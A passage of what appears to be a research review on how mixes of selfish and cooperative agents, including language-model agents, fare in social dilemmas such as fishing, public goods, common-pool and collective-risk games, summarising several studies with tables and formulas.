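Homogeneous populations of altruists earned a high total reward but scored low on equality, because nearly all of the reward went to a few agents. Every agent preferred the others to have the apples, but somebody had to eat them. Most agents came to serve the group, while a few specialised in collecting the reward, contrary to their own preferences.

The mixed populations at 75° shared their rewards far more evenly than the altruists, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much. McKee and colleagues examined one such population in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, such agents cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. But the mixed populations had a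 lower average target than the pure altruists, and there was no homogeneous population at 75° for comparison, so either the average or the mix could explain the improvement.

McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's reward, which is low when a few agents take everything. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in homogeneous ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in homogeneous ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the comparisons pooled populations with different average dispositions. Two thirds of the homogeneous populations consisted entirely of egoists or entirely of altruists, and no mixed population had an average that extreme.

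A better test uses only the mixed populations, because those with the same average target differed in spread. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median reward when the average target was high (p = 0.03 for the interaction). There was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

### Unfamiliar partners

McKee and colleagues took the higher median reward as a sign that agents from mixed populations had learned behaviour that would work in a wider range of groups. This is plausible, because an agent that trains with varied partners cannot rely on one fixed role. But the groups they measured were drawn from the same 30 agents that had trained together, so the experiment did not test how agents would behave with partners they had not trained with.

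Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. For three two-player games, they trained partners with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle means wanting the other player to do badly. They then trained a new, selfish agent against these partners and tested it on players it had not trained with, including some who retaliate after a defection. For comparison, they trained another agent against only selfish partners. Scores range from 0, the worst result of any agent tested, to 1, the best.

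| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

Varied partners helped only in Stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In that game, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, the worst outcome occurs when both players defect. The agent learned to adapt there too, but it still scored lower because most of the strangers tended to defect.

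The agent did not learn this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its training partners differed in how much they cooperated, but none of them responded to what the other player did, so always defecting was the best reply to all of them. Training with partners that cooperate at different rates does not prepare an agent for conditional cooperators if it never meets any. The experiment also does not hold the average fixed, because the varied partners had an average target of 30° and the selfish ones 0°.

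### One cooperator among current models

Language models now play harder versions of the same games. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) hid some of the rules, such as which combination of tools removes which kind of waste, and gave teams of five agents five trials to work them out. The agents could keep notes but could not talk to each other.

In teams that ran on a single model, discovering the rules often raised rewards but did not ensure cooperation. Fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river, and every team eventually exhausted the orchard in the harvesting game. Guo and colleagues also tested a mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three open models. One cooperative agent lowered its own reward to keep the river usable for everyone, but it could not prevent the orchard from being exhausted.

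This is because cleaning the river benefits everyone, so one hard-working agent can make up for the others, whereas if one agent spares an apple in the orchard, another can still eat it. If the average willingness to help is fixed, concentrating it in one agent should therefore do less harm at the river than in the orchard. The experiment does not test this directly, since swapping models changes both the average and the mix.

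### Fishing with fixed rules

The next study compares selfish, altruistic and mixed populations around one shared stock, first with simple programs and then with language models. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper for the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, simulated ten villagers who fish in a lake. A villager who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches α·e·R fish, where R is the current stock and α is fishing efficiency. If R⁺ fish remain after everyone has fished, the next round starts with

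R⁺ + r·R⁺(1 − R⁺/K)

fish, where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. Gupta and colleagues set r at 0.2 for a harsh environment and 0.6 for a rich one. With K at 300, the lake can replace at most 15 fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one.

Every villager also has to eat a fixed amount each round. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so a population can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

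In the rule-based version, altruists started with an effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish agents started between 0.7 and 1. The two types also differed in how large a catch they considered acceptable and how often they punished overfishing. The paper's text describes altruists as punishing more, but its list of parameters gives selfish agents the higher punishment rate.

Over 100 runs per condition, altruists lasted longest in the harsh environment, where selfish agents fished the lake empty. In the rich environment, selfish populations outlasted altruistic ones, in which some agents starved while the lake was still well stocked. A half-and-half mix lasted longest of all.

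Gupta and colleagues attribute this result to variation. From time to time, an agent i compares itself with a random agent k and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i))),

where P is an agent's recent payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. If the two earn the same, copying is a coin flip. If k earns much more, copying is almost certain. This process can favour better strategies only if the strategies differ. In a population of altruists, nobody starts with an effort above 0.5, so higher efforts can appear only through small random changes. A mixed population already contains both low and high efforts, and copying can change their shares quickly. From the starting ranges, the variance in effort is 0.0075 in either single-type population and 0.07 in the mix, more than nine times as much.

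The mixed population's average effort could also explain its result. The altruists' average effort was 0.35, the selfish agents' 0.85 and the mixed population's 0.6. Perhaps 0.6 is a better level for the rich lake, and ten agents who all started near it would have done just as well. Gupta and colleagues did not include such a population, so they cannot separate the effect of variation from that of a moderate average.

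### The same lake with language models

For the language-model version, Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a short personal strategy as a persona prompt. An altruist might get "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish agent "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant." The agents did not know the formulas that governed the lake. Each round, they chose an effort level, could pay to punish another agent, rewrote their personal strategy and voted on a policy for the community. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition.

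In the harsh environment, altruistic populations of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, as they did in the rule-based version. Populations of the smaller models collapsed early regardless of their prompts.

In the rich environment, smaller models often did better with selfish prompts, because altruists sometimes caught too little to live on. DeepSeek-R1 populations often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually ended at around 30. The mixed population did not consistently do best. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists accounted for only 2%.

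The advantage of mixing disappeared because language-model agents read about their neighbours' efforts and earnings and then revise their own strategies in words, instead of copying their neighbours' strategies. An altruist that sees a richer neighbour may reword its commitment to the lake without giving it up. Gupta and colleagues found that, for this reason, behaviour stayed close to the starting prompt. Better strategies in a mixed population therefore do not reliably replace worse ones.

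Some models also need less variation, because they can work out a better policy themselves even if no agent starts with it. In one example from the rich environment, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents began by agreeing on the maximum effort of 1.0. The DeepSeek agents had cut it to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o agents took until round 30 to agree on 0.6 or lower.

Learning from neighbours could even do harm. The researchers reran the simulation with three of the models, removing the vote, the information about neighbours' success, or both. Populations with only the information lasted 17.6 rounds on average, little better than the 16.2 rounds of those with neither. Populations with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds, and the selfish populations among them lasted 38.2. Early in a run, the richest villager may be the one who overfishes most, and imitating that villager depletes the lake.

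The altruists may have starved because language models are more generally reluctant to take resources. In an extraction game in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 141 of the 540 language-model agents could stay solvent only by extracting heavily, which would have harmed no one else. None of them chose the maximum extraction, and between 22% and 32% of them became insolvent. If models hold back even when restraint helps no one, a selfish prompt may bring them closer to a sensible level of harvesting, which would explain why it sometimes helped in the rich lake.

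These results concern agents that revise their plans during play. If models instead write complete strategies in advance, as in Willis and colleagues' common-pool games, copying can work as it does for rule-based agents.

### Cooperators who punish

Agents that contribute the same amount can still differ in how they treat free riders. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* using the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill. Each diner would rather have the premium meal, since the others pay most of the extra cost, but the group is better off if everyone orders the budget meal.

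Each language-model agent was given one of four archetypes from a 1992 mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson. An easy-going cooperator always orders the budget meal and never punishes anyone. A cooperator-punisher also orders the budget meal but punishes those who do not. A moralist does the same and also punishes diners who fail to punish free riders. A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until punished, and the budget meal from then on.

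The first three types of agent have the same disposition if disposition means how often an agent cooperates. Suppose one reluctant cooperator and three easy-going ones share a table. The three easy-going diners order the budget meal in every round and the reluctant one does not, so cooperation stays at 75%. If a cooperator-punisher replaces one of the easy-going diners, the first round is the same, but the punisher then punishes the reluctant cooperator, and everyone cooperates from the second round on. Both tables start with the same average disposition, yet one ends at 75% cooperation and the other at 100%. This follows from the definitions and does not depend on how any particular model behaves.

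Punishing, however, lowers the punisher's payoff by k as well as the target's by p. A cooperator in the same group who doesn't punish gets the benefit without losing k. If agents imitate those with higher payoffs, they will tend to copy the cooperators who don't punish, and the punishers may disappear while free riders remain. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) calls this the second-order free-rider problem. Moralists counter it by reducing the payoff of agents who don't punish.

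Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten rounds each. Each simulation had eight agents running on Llama 3 70B, split into two groups of four. After each round, agents could switch to the archetype of a randomly chosen agent, and were more likely to do so the more that agent had earned. The simulations used two starting mixes and three settings for the cost of punishment, one of which gave no figures and left the model to decide.

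| Starting mix | Costs left to the model | Target pays 3, punisher pays 1 | Target pays 6, punisher pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reluctant cooperators (25%), 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going cooperator | reluctant cooperators take over by round 2 | reluctant cooperators disappear; moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | moralists quickly take over |
| 3 reluctant cooperators (37.5%), 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going cooperator | reluctant cooperators dominate | moralists take over | reluctant cooperators disappear; moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

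The agents always chose the meal that their archetype required, and they punished almost as reliably. The prompted dispositions therefore carry more weight here than in studies where a persona changes only a model's self-reports.

When costs were explicit, punishing archetypes displaced reluctant cooperators from both starting mixes. When costs were not explicit, reluctant cooperators won from both, probably because the punishments the model chose were too small to outweigh the gain from the premium meal. At least half of the agents were willing to punish at the start of every run, so having punishers in the population was not enough unless their punishment outweighed what free riders gained.

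Six simulations, one per condition, cannot support much more than that. Chance probably determines whether moralists end up alone or share the population with cooperator-punishers. Once nobody orders the premium meal, neither type has anyone to punish, so both earn the same and agents switch between them at random. With only eight agents, this can produce large swings in the number of each type. The experiment also did not compare populations with equal cooperation rates and different numbers of punishers. Replacing the moralists and cooperator-punishers with easy-going cooperators would have allowed this comparison, because the same number of agents would have ordered the budget meal in the first round.

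Language models may not become punishers without being told to. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules for their own societies in 30 runs across three environments. They often suggested penalties, but always for the system or an overseer to apply. No group proposed that agents spend their own resources to punish each other, although the public goods environment let an agent remove 3 units from another for each unit it spent. For comparison, the study also ran an evolutionary search over rules, which did find a rule of this kind.

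Punishment can fail to produce cooperation even when agents lose little by punishing and do it often. McKee and colleagues' selfish reinforcement learners fired their punishment beams so often at first that they earned negative rewards. They soon learned to stop punishing each other but never learned to share the orchard or clean the river.

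## Selfish and collective strategies in groups of up to 256

An agent that sees only how many others cooperated can't single out free riders to punish. It can respond to free riding only by no longer cooperating, which also hurts the cooperators in the group. Willis and colleagues study this situation in the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games, with groups of 4 to 256 agents.

### Strategies written in advance

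If 256 agents each asked a language model for a move every round, a 20-round game would take 5,120 requests. Willis and colleagues instead have the model write complete strategies, which they can reuse in any number of games. They took this approach from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which applied it to the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

The prompt gives the rules of the game. Players are anonymous, cannot communicate, and learn after each round only how many opponents cooperated. The prompt then asks for a strategy, using one of the Collective or Selfish wordings. The model first writes its plan, then code that returns a move for any history of the game. The researchers discard programs that crash and ask for new code from the same plan. They keep programs with faulty logic because a deployed assistant could make the same mistakes.

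They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. A developer can read and test such strategies before an agent uses any of them on a user's behalf.

For the public goods game, the paper prints the strategy closest to the centre of each set. GPT-5.4 Mini's Collective strategy contributes in the first round, then contributes whenever at least half the group did so in the previous round. Its Selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes only after at least two rounds in which half or more of its opponents contributed, and it stops contributing permanently after two bad rounds in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5's Collective strategy is more forgiving and still contributes a quarter of the time when nobody else did.

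### Fingerprints

To compare strategies, Willis and colleagues record how each one responds to every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. In each round, from 0 to 3 opponents can cooperate, so there are 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two, and so on up to 4,096 after six. Including the empty history before the first round, the total is 5,461. Because some strategies use random numbers, they run each strategy 30 times on each history and take its average cooperation rate. The list of these 5,461 rates is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

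The table repeats the average cooperation rates for the public goods game and adds those for the other two games.

| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective-risk | Common-pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
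| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The same instruction produces different levels of cooperation from different models in these games too. In the common-pool game, GPT's Collective strategies cooperate twice as often as Gemini's, which cooperate only slightly more often than Claude's Selfish strategies.

These averages give a lot of weight to the final round, because three quarters of the histories (4,096 of 5,461) lead to a decision in that round. Selfish strategies almost always defect then, so the table doesn't show that Gemini's are far more likely to cooperate at the start of the game than those of the other two models.

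Strategies also vary within the Collective and Selfish sets. Willis and colleagues divide the distance between the centres of a model's two sets by the typical distance of a strategy from the centre of its own set. In the public goods game, this ratio is 2.0 for Claude, 1.8 for GPT and 0.9 for Gemini. In the common-pool game, it is 0.7 for Claude and 0.6 for Gemini. A ratio below 1 means that changing the attitude moves the centre less than the typical distance between a strategy and its set's centre.

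The wording of the instructions explains part of this overlap. In the common-pool game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the Selfish set than to their strategies for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A group whose agents all have Collective instructions is therefore already a mixed population.

### Welfare as the Collective share changes

The next experiment used self-play, so all the strategies in a group came from one model. For groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, the researchers varied the number of Collective strategies from none to all. They drew 200 random groups for each composition, and each group played 20 rounds. They measured welfare efficiency, which is 0 for the worst possible total payoff and 1 for the best.

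In the public goods game, each extra contributor adds the same amount to the total payoff, so welfare efficiency is the share of moves that are cooperative. If agents didn't react to each other's moves, efficiency would change linearly with the Collective share, so any curve must come from those reactions.

In Claude and GPT groups, welfare collapses when the Collective share falls to around 40%. Willis and colleagues infer that these models' Collective strategies keep cooperating as long as a large enough minority of opponents cooperates. When most members are Selfish, GPT groups come close to the worst possible outcome, in which everyone defects in every round.

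Gemini groups maintain good welfare even when every member is Selfish, although their average disposition would suggest poor welfare. In a half-and-half group, the fingerprint rates average 26.5% for Gemini and 38% for both Claude and GPT. Willis and colleagues attribute Gemini's robustness largely to its Selfish strategies' tendency to cooperate in the first round, which leads conditional cooperators to keep cooperating.

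**Collective risk.** In this game, the payoff is nonlinear in the number of contributors. Half the group must contribute to avert the disaster, and each member then receives two units. In a group of 64 where nobody contributes, everyone keeps one unit and efficiency is 24%. With 31 contributors it is 0%, because they give up their units without averting the disaster. One more contributor raises it to 100%, but it is only 75% if all 64 contribute, since 32 would have been enough.

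Groups of all three models do best when about half their members are Collective, and they contribute more than necessary above that share. Claude groups achieve high welfare at about 40% Collective, while GPT groups need about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%.

When most members are Selfish, outcomes deteriorate faster in larger groups. This may be because small groups sometimes reach the threshold by luck. If each agent contributes with probability 0.3, a group of four gets the two contributors it needs about 35% of the time, but a group of 64 gets the 32 it needs in fewer than one in a thousand rounds.

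**Common pool.** In this game the bend comes from the stock. Let s be the stock as a share of its maximum and f the share of players who harvest with restraint. After the harvest, sf/2 remains, and regrowth brings the stock to

(sf/2)(3 − sf).

If f stays constant, the stock settles where this equals s, which gives s = 3/f − 2/f². The stock stays full if everyone shows restraint, but settles at 86% if nine in ten do, 62.5% if eight in ten do, and 44% if three quarters do. It dies out if two thirds or fewer do. Adding a few heavy harvesters to a restrained group therefore does little damage at first, but the damage from each additional one grows quickly.

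The strategies can reduce or worsen this effect because they respond mainly to the level of the stock. Claude's Selfish strategies, for example, start aggressively but are more restrained later, when the stock is likely to be low. Claude and GPT groups achieve high welfare at every size if all members are Collective, but those with a Selfish majority do worse as they get larger. Gemini groups of four do well regardless of composition, but groups of 64 reach only 50% efficiency even when every member is Collective.

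### Separate groups or mixed groups

These experiments change the average disposition and the composition together, but each curve also contains a comparison at the same average. Suppose an operator has equal numbers of Collective and Selfish agents and can either put the two types in separate groups or put equal numbers of both in every group. The agents are the same in both cases, so any average of their dispositions is the same too.

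Let W(x) be the welfare efficiency of a group with Collective share x. When half of all agents are Collective, separate groups average (W(0) + W(1))/2 and mixed groups give W(1/2). Mixing is better if W(1/2) is higher than that average and worse if it is lower. For any other overall share x, the comparison is between W(x) and (1 − x)W(0) + xW(1), which lies on the straight line between the ends of the curve.

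In the simplest case, each agent either always cooperates or always defects. The table gives the results for groups of 64 over 20 rounds, calculated from the payoff rules.

| Game | Separate groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50% | 50% |
| Collective-risk | 50% | 100% |
| Common-pool | 47% | 14% |

Whether players are mixed or separated makes no difference in the public goods game. In the collective-risk game, mixed groups have exactly the number of contributors they need, while separate groups have either none or twice as many. In the common-pool game, heavy harvesting by half the players is enough to ruin the stock, so it is better to put the heavy harvesters in groups of their own.

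Conditional strategies make the arrangement matter in the public goods game too. In groups of 64 that contain only the two printed GPT strategies, if fewer than half the members are Collective, those members contribute once and then stop for good because too few others contributed. If at least half are Collective, they keep contributing, the Selfish members join them in round 3, and everyone contributes until the Selfish members defect in round 20.

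| Collective share of the population | Separate groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | about 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 92.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 96% |

When 25% of the agents are Collective, separating the two types preserves cooperation in a quarter of the groups, while mixing them ends it in all of them. At 50%, mixing works much better than separating because the Collective members get the Selfish ones to cooperate too. The best arrangement can therefore depend on the proportion of each type, even if the agents and the game stay the same.

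An even split is also the easiest mix to get wrong. If an operator draws groups of four at random from a half-and-half population instead of assigning two of each type to each group, 5 in 16 groups have fewer than two Collective members, and average efficiency is about 65%.

Results from the full sets of strategies also favor mixing at an even split, although less precisely. In the collective-risk game, all three models do best when about half the group is Collective, so mixing the types is better than separating them. In the public goods game, the collapse near 40% suggests that mixing is better for Claude and GPT when the types are equally common, and that separating becomes better once the Collective share is clearly below 40%. The choice matters less for Gemini because its all-Selfish groups already do well.

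None of these comparisons includes a homogeneous population of moderate agents, so they can show how to arrange two given types, but not whether a population of two types is better than one of agents halfway between them.

### When users copy each other

Mixed groups earn the highest total, but they may not last because their Collective users have a reason to switch strategies. In the half-and-half groups of GPT strategies, a Selfish user earns 40 units over the 20 rounds and a Collective user earns 37. In separate groups, Collective users earn 40 and Selfish users only 20.

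Willis and colleagues simulate such switching in a population of 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user plays at least four games in random groups, which can now contain strategies from several models. Each user i then looks at a random user j and copies j's model and attitude with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))), the same rule as in Gupta and colleagues' fishing simulation. β sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying, and π is a user's total payoff, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest a single player could earn and 1 the highest. A user who changes model or attitude gets a new strategy from the matching set, because users can tell each other which instruction they gave but usually cannot see the strategy it produced.

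In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) used this formula to cover the range from random drift, when β is 0, to strict imitation of higher earners, when β is very large.

Willis and colleagues set β to 1, so copying depends only loosely on success. The lowest possible earner copies the highest 73% of the time, and the highest copies the lowest 27% of the time. In the GPT example, the 3-unit gap is about 5% of the possible range, so a Collective user who looks at a Selfish one switches 51.3% of the time, while the reverse happens 48.7% of the time. This small difference can still change a population over the 2,000 generations of a run. In each generation, every user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance of being replaced at random, so a type that disappears can return.

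The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective-risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of cooperative moves. In groups of four, only 40% of users chose the Collective attitude, but agents cooperated in 65% of moves. In groups of 64, 11% of users chose it, and agents cooperated in only 4% of moves. Conditional strategies thus increase cooperation when it is common and reduce it when it is rare.

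In a group of 64, universal defection in the collective-risk game would score 24%, so the 23% there does not reflect successful cooperation, even though it is higher than the 4% in the public goods game. The few agents who contribute never avert the disaster, so they lower the total slightly. In groups of four, universal defection would score only 14%, so the 57% there means that many groups succeed.

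The share of Collective users can also be a poor guide to welfare. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4 in the common-pool game with groups of four, the Collective share fell from 56% to 12%, but efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. Selfish Gemini users had grown to 87% of the population, and Gemini's strategies manage the stock well in small groups whether the attitude is Selfish or Collective.

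### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. All-Collective groups attract imitators because they earn a lot, and such groups are more likely to form by chance when groups are small. In a population that is half Collective and half Selfish, a Collective user in a random group of four has only Collective partners one time in eight, while in a group of 64 the chance is less than one in a quintillion.

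With the GPT strategies, for example, Selfish users earn more than Collective users in every mixed group of four. But when groups of four are drawn at random from a population split evenly between the two, Collective users earn 35.8 units on average across all groups and Selfish users 30.4. In three cases out of eight, a Collective user is the second in the group, which makes a group that would have collapsed cooperate and raises that user's earnings by 16.5 units. In groups of 64, a single user's attitude decides the outcome only about 10% of the time, and Collective users earn about 0.25 units less than Selfish users.

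This can happen in groups that are only partly Collective, but it requires conditional strategies. If each agent either always cooperates or always defects, a cooperator in a random group earns on average 1 − k/n less per round than a defector. Small groups reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it.

Willis and colleagues keep k at 2 for both group sizes, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. The decline in cooperation could therefore come partly from this larger loss and partly from the smaller differences between large groups. Raising k in proportion to n would separate the two explanations in the public goods game.

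Lucky groupings do not seem to explain the advantage of small groups. Luck evens out more when users play more games, but efficiency in groups of four barely changed (63%, 57% and 90% in the three games) when each user played at least 16 games per generation instead of four. The results depend more on β. At β = 0.25, public goods efficiency was 71% in groups of four and 19% in groups of 64. At β = 4, it was 49% and 1%. Large groups did worse in all three games at every setting.

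Biologists have found similar effects of group size in other models. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, modelled groups that grow and split, and found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m,

where b and c are the benefit and cost of helping, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. Dividing 512 individuals into 128 groups of four would require a benefit only about 1.03 times the cost, while eight groups of 64 would require a benefit nine times the cost. These figures are only a rough analogy for Willis and colleagues' simulation, where groups form afresh for each game instead of staying together.

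Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that, in evolutionary models of the repeated many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), however, models repeated public goods games in which altruists who respond to earlier rounds can spread even in large groups. Willis and colleagues ran their imitation experiment only with groups of 4 and 64, so it does not show at what group size between the two cooperation breaks down, or whether it does so suddenly.

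Their users also compare themselves with anyone in the population, which helps cooperation because users in failing groups can notice successful ones elsewhere. Real users may compare themselves mainly with colleagues or neighbours. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) shows that local competition between groups can hinder cooperation, because cooperative groups then compete mostly with each other.

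### Simplified agents and users

Agents in these games can only cooperate or defect. An assistant that shares an online service could reduce its requests by a tenth, and others could respond just as gradually. Muralidharan and colleagues' agents adjusted their contributions by fractions of a unit. With more than two options, the collapse near 40% might be more gradual.

Anonymity has a larger effect on how widely the results apply. It rules out reputations, agreements and punishment aimed at particular agents, all of which could support cooperation in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments need such mechanisms. The low efficiencies are therefore best read as a warning about systems whose agents affect each other but cannot identify or talk to each other.

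Each strategy can respond to events during a game, but only in ways its author anticipated. GPT's printed Collective strategy has no way to restart cooperation after a bad round, so a group of agents using it can remain stuck at zero even if all of them would prefer to cooperate. A model that chose each move during the game might notice the problem and try again, but it might also discover that it could exploit the others. Fixed strategies therefore do not necessarily make the results too pessimistic.

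All three models are small, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort to control costs. More capable models would not necessarily cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. The first version of Willis and colleagues' paper (February 2026) tested different models and found that newer ones tended to produce worse outcomes for society when agents put individual gain first.

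The imitation model also leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching, and any preference that does not depend on payoffs. These could slow the move towards Selfish instructions or stop it early, but they could equally keep users on a harmful combination of model and attitude after a better one becomes available.

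## Five commercial models facing a shared risk

The agents in Willis and colleagues' games followed strategies that a model had written before play began. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead had models choose every move during the game. Their version of the collective-risk game also let players contribute different amounts and see what each of the others had contributed.

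### A target of 120

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, then sees all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group is held, in which everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p and otherwise keeps them. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, which Huynh and colleagues call the fair share.

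Whether the target is worth reaching depends on p. If everyone contributes the fair share, each player finishes with 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each finishes with 40(1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal at p = 1/2, so a group maximises its average payoff by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

Individual incentives change at the same point. Suppose the pool is going to reach exactly 120 and a player's share is x. Contributing x leaves the player with 40 − x. Contributing nothing makes the group miss the target and leaves the player with 40(1 − p) on average, so the player gains nothing by dropping out as long as x is at most 40p. Six shares of this size can add up to 120 only if p is at least 1/2. If nobody else contributes, however, a player does best to contribute nothing whenever p is below 1, because one player's 40 units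 cannot reach the target.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind a business might use to run many agents, each from a different provider: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They had six copies of each model play together at 11 levels of risk, and repeated some of these games with different prompts or with added questions about payoffs. They also placed each model with five scripted partners, and mixed every pair of models in every ratio from one-to-five to five-to-one. They ran ten games per condition, 3,950 in total.

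### Similar averages in self-play

The table shows the average total contribution per agent when all six agents ran on the same model.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Groups reaching the target, all positive risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 77 of 100 |
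| Qwen | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2 of 100 |
| Grok | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100 of 100 |

Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive risk. All the models except GPT also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution costs the agent money and helps nobody. People respond to the risk much more. In the original experiment with this game, which Huynh and colleagues cite, half of the human groups succeeded when the risk was 0.9, but none did when it was 0.1.

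Models with similar average contributions had very different results. The Qwen agents' average was less than 2 units below Gemini's, but their groups almost always failed to reach the target. Qwen agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them contributed nothing in the last. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if each agent had repeated its ninth-round contribution in the last round.

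GPT and Gemini groups had nearly the same averages but different success rates. At p = 0.1 both averaged 20.0 units, but GPT groups reached the target in eight games out of ten and Gemini groups in all ten. At p = 0.6 GPT groups averaged 20.1 units, and one in ten still failed. Across all positive risks, GPT groups averaged 19.9 units and failed in 23 of 100 games, while Gemini groups averaged 20.0 and never failed. A gap of one or two games at a single risk level could be luck, but the overall gap is too large for that.

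The totals of Gemini groups hardly varied, because almost every agent contributed exactly 2 in every round. GPT totals varied more, and a surplus in one group cannot make up for a shortfall in another. GPT agents tended to skip the last round when contributions of 2 from the other five would have been enough, and the group fails if several agents skip at once. GPT groups that were exactly on pace before the last round succeeded in 92% of 99 games, while those ahead of pace succeeded in only 27% of 26. The comparison shows that the average is not enough to predict success, but it does not test the effect of mixing, because all these groups were homogeneous.

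Misunderstanding the rules does not explain the flat contributions. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent per group whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target pays more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT 84%, and all three changed their answer with the risk. Yet the same agents contributed an average of 20.1 units at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9.

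### Scripted partners

In self-play, a model whose copies all contribute 2 never plays with partners who contribute a different amount. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed single agents with five partners who always contributed the same amount. The table gives the agent's average total over 50 games with each kind of partner.

| Model | Partners always contribute 0 | Partners always contribute 2 | Partners always contribute 4 |
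|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |
| Best response | 0 | 0 below p = 1/2, 20 above | 0 |

When an agent's partners contribute nothing, the group cannot reach 120 whatever the agent does, and when they always contribute 4, the group reaches 120 without the agent's help. The agent's best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but every agent contributed something in all of these games. The same was true in further games with partners who copied the group's average contribution. Agents played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 the optimal total contribution happened to be 20.

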